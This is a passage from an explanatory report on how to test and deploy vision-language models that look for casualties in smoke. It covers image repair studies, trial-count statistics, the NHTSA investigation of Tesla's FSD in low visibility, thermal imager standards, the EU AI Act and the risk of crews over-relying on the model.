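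A repair step changes every picture it processes, including good ones, so the test needs at least four conditions: clean and degraded pictures, each with and without the repair. It also needs more than one severity level, because Park and colleagues' brightening networks helped in near-total darkness but did harm in milder darkness.

In *Robust-U1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all four. They started from BAGEL, an open model that can generate pictures and answer questions about them. They trained it to redraw a damaged picture and then answer using both versions. The table gives its scores out of 100 on R-Bench, a test with realistic image damage.

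| Picture | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Damaged | 56.1 | 74.0 |

On average, the repair did no harm to clean pictures and regained about 18 of the 22 points that the damage had cost.

The full system was slow, taking 55 seconds per answer compared with 1.8 for an ordinary model. A version that repaired only the images it judged to be damaged took 24.6 seconds and scored 70.8. A crew in a burning room could not wait that long, though an instructor reviewing a drill could.

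### How much the repair itself contributed

A perfect repair could regain at most the accuracy lost to image degradation, which was 24 points for the Qwen3.6 models on RoboStressBench's paired pictures. InternVL3.5 lost only 0.1 points, but it had little accuracy to lose because it scored 10.0% on the clean pictures.

Wu and colleagues also tested a method called StressDART on the benchmark. It works in three steps:

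1. Qwen3-VL-4B names the main difficulty in the picture, such as darkness or glare.
2. An AI image editor makes a matching change, for example brightening the picture or enlarging a small object. If no safe correction exists, it leaves the picture alone or changes it only slightly.
3. Qwen3-VL-4B answers the question using the original and the edited picture.

Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 49.0%, or to 48.9% with the edited picture alone. But the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 49.7% without any repair. Switching to it would be simpler than adding an image editor and would not risk changing the evidence.

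The editor may also have had an advantage, because Wu and colleagues used the same tool, Qwen-Image-Edit, to create some of the difficult pictures. It could be better at undoing its own changes than at removing real smoke or darkness. They did not report how the method affects clean pictures.

The best model, the open Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1% overall, ahead of the larger closed models GPT-5.5 (46.2%) and Gemini 3.1 (44.8%). Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, because a predicted box counts towards the overall score only if its IoU is at least 0.95. GPT-5.5 met that standard 15.0% of the time, but 80.3% of its boxes reached the usual threshold of 0.5, close to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 82.0%. The looser threshold is more relevant to finding a casualty. In pictures that were too dark overall, GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.3%.

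Robust-U1 scored 16 points higher than BAGEL overall, but the gain was about 35 points on captions, 8 on free-text questions and 6 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5-turbo graded the captions and free-text answers. A gain of 6 to 8 points is more realistic for questions such as whether a door is open. Some of Robust-U1's gain came from extra training in reasoning, which raised BAGEL's overall score by 4 points without training in repair.

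Separate repair programs did worse. Tang and colleagues ran images through four of them, including one that removes haze, before passing the images to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scores ranged from 45.8 to 55.1. In their timing test, a standard model with no repair scored 62.0. If that model was also Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all four programs lowered its score.

### When repair erases or invents evidence

Tang and colleagues describe three kinds of false detail that image repair can add. It can turn a blurry circle into a face, give a red car the wrong colour, or replace an unreadable number plate with a sharp but made-up number. Repair can also remove things. In one example, BAGEL was asked which way a vehicle was travelling. Before the extra training, it described its restored picture as having no vehicle in the road.

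To estimate the harm, they compared answers based on the repaired picture with answers based on the clean original:

| | BAGEL | Robust-U1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 74.2% | 92.3% |
| Right on the original, wrong on the repair | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong on the original, right on the repair | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Wrong on both, with different answers | 8.1% | 2.8% |

The 4.1% includes cases where the repair misled the model and cases where the damage had already destroyed evidence that the repair could not restore. To separate them, a tester should also compare the model's answers on the damaged and repaired pictures. If the model was right on the damaged picture and wrong after the repair, the repair caused the error. Wu and colleagues report that this sometimes happened with StressDART, when the editor changed something relevant to the question or the first step identified the wrong difficulty.

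A repair test also needs pictures in which smoke hides the answer completely, so that "cannot tell" is still the correct response after repair. Suppose a model abstains on 25 of 30 such pictures before repair and on 10 afterwards. Repair would then have led to 15 more unsupported answers, even if accuracy on the other pictures improved. Robust-U1's published sample questions have no "cannot tell" option, so they could not be used to detect this.

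Tang et al. and Wu et al. give the model both the original and the repaired image, which keeps the original evidence available. A firefighter or instructor should also get both images, with the repaired one clearly labeled.

### Closer to the original is not always more useful

How closely a repaired image matches the clean picture can be a poor guide to how much the repair helps a model, although it can be measured without asking a model any questions. In Robust-U1, the first stage of training cut the typical pixel error from about 49 brightness levels to 23, but the score on R-Bench rose by only 2 points. A second stage, which rewarded the model for preserving both the picture's structure and its content, reduced the error by less than 2 more levels but added about 6.5 points to the score.

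Tang and colleagues attribute a larger effect to the second stage, about 13 points. But that comparison also includes the effect of training in reasoning, which the first-stage model did not have.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, tried to repair the image encoder's numerical output, called features, instead of the picture. They trained a small network to turn a damaged picture's features into those of the clean version. They then fed the repaired features to four language models through connectors trained only on clean pictures. They also retrained the connectors on either repaired or unrepaired features.

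The next table shows accuracy on TallyQA, a test of counting objects. Each score is an average over clean, moderately damaged and heavily damaged pictures.

| Model | No repair | Repair | Retrained, no repair | Retrained, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.0% | 49.0% | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.0% | 48.6% | 55.4% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 60.3% | 58.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| OneVision-2 | 32.8% | 34.0% | 35.6% | 36.7% |

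Across four models and nine benchmarks, repair without retraining raised the score in only 6 of 36 cases. After the connectors were retrained, the repaired features beat the unrepaired ones in only 10 of 36.

These results are weaker evidence against feature repair than they seem, because the network tested often failed to repair the features. On a sample of pictures from GQA, a general question-answering test, it moved the features further from the clean ones, lowering their cosine similarity from 0.988 to 0.894. A second network, trained on more varied pictures, brought features slightly closer to the clean ones in a separate test. With the original connector, this second network slightly raised LLaVA-1.5's scores on two of seven benchmarks and lowered them on the other five.

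A similarity of 0.988 before repair also means the damage had barely changed the features, so there was little to recover. The damage was blur, noise, compression and exposure changes. Dense smoke would probably change the features much more, so a good repair network could help more there.

Retraining the connector was more dependable, but some of the benefit came from the extra training itself. For LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, retraining on repaired features raised the score by 0.85 points, while retraining only on clean pictures passed through the same repair network raised it by 0.53. A fire service that has smoky training pictures could try retraining on them directly before adding a repair step, as long as it also retrains on clean pictures alone as a control.

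### Help that depends on knowing the answer

Spoken hints are another possible remedy. HorusEye, the framework that Yara tested, reports a 47.3% improvement from them on "thermal" pictures. That figure is not evidence that hints would help at a fire, because the pictures are only grey versions of colour photographs, and both the hints and the choice of pictures depend on the right answer.

In the test, a model draws a box around a person who matches a description. A program compares the box with the correct one and gives a hint such as "look more to the left", and the model tries again. After a second hint, it draws a third box. In a real search, nobody could give these hints without already knowing where the person was.

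The test also includes only pictures where the first box had an IoU below 0.5. Some of those first attempts were probably unlucky, so a second attempt might have been better even without a hint. Because the test leaves out good first boxes, it can't measure whether hints would make them worse.

The improvement is less impressive in absolute terms. Gemini 2.0 Flash's mean IoU on the grey pictures rose from 0.202 to 0.298, still well below the usual threshold for a correct box, while Qwen2-VL's fell from 0.115 to 0.109. Gemini's score on clean pictures barely changed, from 0.218 to 0.219, so luck alone probably doesn't explain its gain on the grey ones, and the hints may have had some effect. To measure that effect, a tester would give hints on every picture, not just the failures, and compare the results with those from a plain "look again" and from hints in a random direction. The hints should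 come from a person who has only the information available at the scene.

Yara's test of cropping has the same weakness, because it crops around the person using the true box. Even with that help, cropping had mixed effects. When Gemini judged whether a person was standing, sitting or lying down, cropping raised its accuracy from 94% to 98% on clean pictures but lowered it from 94% to 68% on grey ones. Yara suggests that without colour, the model relied more on the surroundings, such as a chair or the floor. A fairer test would crop around the box the model draws and count how often the crop leaves the person out.

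## Deciding whether a system is reliable enough to use

A model that finds 90% of casualties could help a crew that searches every room anyway, but it could cost lives if the crew skips the rooms it reports as empty. Test scores alone therefore can't settle whether a fire service should use a model. The service also has to decide what the model is for and which errors it can accept, in five steps:

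1. State the job and the conditions of use.
2. List the errors that could hurt someone.
3. Set a tolerable rate for each error.
4. Test the model in the stated conditions.
5. Decide what happens when conditions go beyond them.

Smith and Falkestein-Smith give fire services similar advice in *AI risk management*. Both belong to an NFPA task group on AI, and they build on a general risk framework from NIST. They suggest scrutiny should increase with a system's autonomy and be greatest for life-safety tasks. They do not propose error rates, so a fire service has to work those out for itself.

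### The job and its harmful errors

Suppose a fire service is considering a model that receives frames from a helmet camera and reports possible victims. Its job could be to find any adult or child within 4 metres of the camera, in a room of a house, when visibility in the smoke is at least 5 metres. When visibility is exactly 5 metres, a victim 4 metres away keeps about 9% of their contrast with the background. The description of this job should also name the camera, the lamp, the model version and the prompt, because changing any of them could change the results.

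The same model could be used to add warnings while the crew searches every room as usual, or to mark rooms as clear so that the crew skips them.

| Error | Model adds warnings | Model declares rooms clear |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a victim | The crew searches the room and may still find them | The crew moves on |
| Reports a victim in an empty room | The crew loses about a minute | The crew searches a room it could have skipped |
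| Fails to report that smoke blocks the view | The crew may take silence to mean that nobody is there | The crew skips a room that nobody has seen |

### Setting tolerable rates

The service has to choose the denominator for each rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rooms contain a victim, and the model finds 90% of the victims but also raises false alarms in 5% of the empty rooms. It marks about 908 rooms as clear. About 99.4% of those rooms are empty, but the other five contain five of the 50 victims. For the clearing role, the limit should therefore apply to the share of victims missed.

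Over 1,000 rooms, the same model gives about 93 warnings, of which 48 are false. If each false alarm takes a minute, many crews might accept losing 48 minutes in return for 45 correct warnings.

Current practice is a sensible starting point for the limits. A service should first measure what share of victims its own crews find in drills. If they find 99% with their thermal cameras, as crews did in the study that Veit recalled, a model that declares rooms clear should miss fewer than 1%.

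A model that only adds warnings could miss half the victims and still be useful, as long as the crew searches as carefully as it would without the model. In the example, the maximum acceptable rates could be 50% for missed victims and 5% for false alarms.

Skipping empty rooms lets the crew reach the other rooms sooner. A service could reasonably accept a few more misses in exchange, but only after measuring how much time the model saves and how many more people the crews reach alive.

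### How many trials a claim needs

If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 30 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be almost 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

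A tester can allow some failures by running more trials:

| Failures allowed | Upper bound | Trials for a rate below 1% | Trials for a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The longer tests are less likely to reject a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, one-tenth of a 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. If the test allows two failures in 630 trials, the model's chance of being rejected falls to about 3%.

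The tester must choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose a model fails once in 300 trials, and the tester then adds another 170, hoping for no more failures. If testers are allowed to extend the test this way, a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers correct the model after a failure, the test has to start again with new scenes, because the correction was based partly on the old ones.

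Only trials with a victim count towards the rate of missed victims. If 5% of 300 test rooms contain one, that leaves 15 trials, and even if the system found every victim, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 18%.

#### Each condition needs its own trials

The helmet camera example could have four conditions, combining visibility of 5 or 10 metres with a victim in the open or partly under furniture. To show a miss rate below 1% in each condition, the tester needs 1,200 rooms with victims in total and no misses. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take 12,000 rooms.

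Pooling the conditions would hide the worst one. Six misses in 1,200 trials is a miss rate of 0.5%, but if all six involved half-hidden victims in the thicker smoke, the miss rate for that condition was 2%.

Testing the model for the warning role would take about 480 rooms instead of 1,200. A model that misses 20 of 60 victims in one condition could still pass, because the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 23% to 46%, below the 50% limit. No false alarms in another 60 rooms, all empty, would show that the false alarm rate is below 5%.

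No result so far comes close to what the clearing role requires. Even in EMRD's clear-air searches, 28% of the household objects were missing or wrong in the final maps of the best model, Gemini 4 Argon.

### Why frames from one video are not separate trials

A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. If a model finds the same casualty in every frame, it has still been tested on only one person, position and patch of smoke. Applying the 3/n rule to those frames would put the model's failure rate below 1%, although the test gives almost no evidence about whether it will find the next casualty.

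Partial overlap matters too. When trials come in equal groups, a standard correction estimates how many independent trials they are worth:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose a tester takes 30 frames in each of ten rooms and r is 0.5. The 300 frames are equivalent to about 19 independent trials, so the upper bound on the error rate after a perfect score is roughly 15% instead of 1%. If all the frames from a room always gave the same result, there would be only ten effective trials and the bound would be 26%.

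If a model makes no mistakes on a test, we can't estimate r, because there are no failures to compare. The cautious choice is to count each room or video once. Fire360's test set has 46 videos, so even a model that made no mistakes on them could have a failure rate of about 6% on new videos.

Trials in one training building have a similar problem. The rooms share a layout, wall colour, smoke machine and often a mannequin. A model could fail in homes with patterned carpets, for example, and testers might not find out from these trials. They can move the furniture and change the casualty's clothes and position, but they also need other buildings.

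Simulated scenes are a cheap way to add variety and can expose a model that fails often. They are less useful for proving that failures are rare, since a model may do better in simulated smoke than in real smoke. A library of real recordings would cost more, but a service could test every new model version on it, as long as developers never train on the recordings or use them to choose between versions.

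### When visibility falls below the tested limit

Some fires will go beyond the conditions a service lists, however carefully it lists them. Smith and Falkestein-Smith point out that firefighters meet unique situations every day that an AI system's training did not cover. When that happens, somebody has to notice that the system is outside its limits.

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows what can go wrong. FSD is a driver assistance system that uses cameras to plan a car's path under a driver's supervision. As with a VLM in safety-critical work, its safety depends on software detecting when the cameras can't see and warning a person in time. But FSD is not a general VLM, so its crashes don't show how often a VLM would miss a casualty.

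The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026, the count had risen to nine, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The conditions of concern include glare, fog and dust. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

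Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA also suspects that crashes went unreported, because limits in Tesla's data prevented them from being identified consistently. The nine crashes are therefore only the known cases and can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

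In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and added six more incidents. This step is necessary before a recall, according to a Reuters report cited in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in July. Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that Tesla had until 23 September to answer eight of the questions. By early December, there was no news of a recall or of the investigation closing.

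#### Questions to ask a supplier

The July letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is a useful model for anyone buying a vision system. It asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and requires Tesla to give the visibility range or fog density where it knows them. It also asks:

- which conditions the system recognises and keeps working in
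- which conditions make it hand over control
- which conditions it cannot recognise at all
- how long it takes to notice a problem and alert the driver

A fire service could ask the supplier of a helmet camera model for the same information, with distances for a person on the floor instead of a car.

The service also has to decide what the display shows firefighters when smoke is too thick for the camera. If the model reports only possible victims, the absence of an alert could mean either an empty room or a blocked view. A separate "view blocked" signal would show which it is. In the warning role, the display should probably never show "room clear", since a tired crew could start to use it as a reason to leave.

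The signal should not depend only on the model's confidence, which often stays high when the evidence gets worse. A simple program could measure the contrast in the picture instead. It would sometimes mistake a plain white wall for smoke, and it could miss soot on the lens that blocks only the part of the view containing the victim. The signal therefore needs its own test, in which the smoke thickens past the limit and the tester records how often the signal appears and how long it takes. To show that the signal fails less than 1% of the time, the tester again needs about 300 independent trials without a failure.

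### What the rules cover

Fire services already have a standard for the thermal camera itself. NFPA 1930, 2025 edition (*Standard on Fire and Emergency Service Use of Thermal Imagers*, 2024), also covers radios, ladders, rescue tools and hoses. It takes over the camera requirements of NFPA 1801 (*Standard on Thermal Imagers for the Fire Service*, 2018), which set minimum requirements for image quality, design and performance.

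The Safety Equipment Institute's *SEI Certification Program Manual* (2012), last revised in November 2025, explains how one US certifier applies NFPA 1930. A laboratory tests the equipment every year. A thermal camera counts as a new model if the manufacturer changes its lens, sensor core, display technology, operating system or image-processing algorithm, among other things.

The manual does not mention AI that interprets the picture. A camera could therefore meet the image-quality requirements while software connected to it mislabels a casualty as a rolled-up carpet. If the software runs on a separate tablet, certifying the camera may not involve the software at all.

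Researchers in Slovenia and Belgium, writing in the International Fire and Safety Journal, describe the current methods for testing cameras as sometimes inconsistent, and the process as cumbersome and outdated. Their report, which NFPA's research foundation funded, recommends collecting thermal images from fires and having people score their quality.

No equivalent certification appears to exist for a model that reports victims. The nearest thing is a set of suggestions in the NIST publication *Artificial Intelligence in the Fire Service* (Sampl, Smith and colleagues, 2025). Firefighters, equipment makers and researchers wrote it to guide the use of AI in firefighters' electronic safety equipment and the development of future standards.

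Until a standard exists, a service could apply the certifier's rule about changes and test the system again as a new product whenever the model version, prompt or camera changes. Retesting is particularly important for VLMs that run on a provider's servers, because the provider may update them without the crew noticing.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers software that interprets images only for uses it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

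The article sets no numerical limit. A provider could state 95% accuracy on clear pictures and give no figure for smoke, but it might then struggle to show that this accuracy was appropriate for a firefighting product. A buyer should ask for the accuracy at each severity level and the share of victims missed.

One of the two ways a system can become high-risk under the AI Act is by having a use listed in Annex III. These uses include sorting emergency calls and dispatching firefighters, according to *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). The emergency-response uses quoted in that paper do not include finding victims with a helmet camera.

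The other way a system can be classed as high-risk is through product safety law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, if an outside body must also assess the product. These laws include the EU's rules on personal protective equipment, so a victim detector that forms part of a firefighter's helmet could be high-risk, while the same model on a commander's tablet might not be.

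Neither set of duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the date for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to a summary by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. A European fire service that buys a system before the relevant date would have to put similar requirements in the contract.

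### Early use and over-reliance

Published trials of AI vision with crews inside burning buildings are hard to find. NIST is researching AI that would give firefighters forecasts and other information in real time, but its plan starts with collecting data and is not a field trial. Wildfire detection is further along. In 2023, CAL FIRE, California's state fire agency, began using AI to look for smoke in images from a camera network, with staff checking the detections. A false alarm in this warning role only requires an operator to look at the screen, while one inside a burning building could use up a firefighter's air.

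Without trials, the main argument for early use is that waiting could cause harm. In *The Potential for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, a National Fire Academy paper based on 11 interviews, Chandler (2024) argues that the fire service has been slow to adopt new technology, and that firefighters have died or nearly died in incidents that existing tools and practices could have prevented. This is a good reason to run trials soon, but interviews can't show that a VLM would have helped.

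The opposite worry is that people will trust the system too much. Roman (2024) reports an NFPA Journal interview with someone who saw uses for AI but added a caution to nearly all of them, warning that the fire service can't "take our hands off the digital wheel". Experts at UL Solutions (2026), a company that sells testing and certification, also want people to check AI output before it influences real decisions. They are concerned about outdated or incorrect written guidance. A firefighter can check that guidance by looking it up, but checking a report about a smoke-filled room means searching the room.

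Over-reliance on a fairly good model could cancel out its benefit. Suppose a crew alone misses ten of 100 victims, and the model finds half of the people the crew misses. Together they miss five. If the crew searches less carefully because it expects a warning, and its own misses rise to 20, the total goes back to ten. With any further drop in care, they would miss more victims than the crew would have missed without the model.

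A cautious first step is to run the model during real incidents without showing its reports to the crew, then compare those reports with what the crew found. This puts nobody at risk from a wrong answer. It measures false alarms quickly, because most rooms are empty, but it measures misses much more slowly. A service that rescues 20 people a year would get at most 20 relevant trials in that time, and even if the model missed nobody, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 14%. Most of the evidence on missed victims therefore has to come from drills.

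If the model passes the tests for the warning role, crews could start to see its reports while still searching every room. The service should keep running drills in which the model does not report a hidden mannequin. If crews find fewer of those mannequins than they did before they had the model, they have started to treat the lack of a report as "clear", and the service should withdraw the model until it has corrected the problem.
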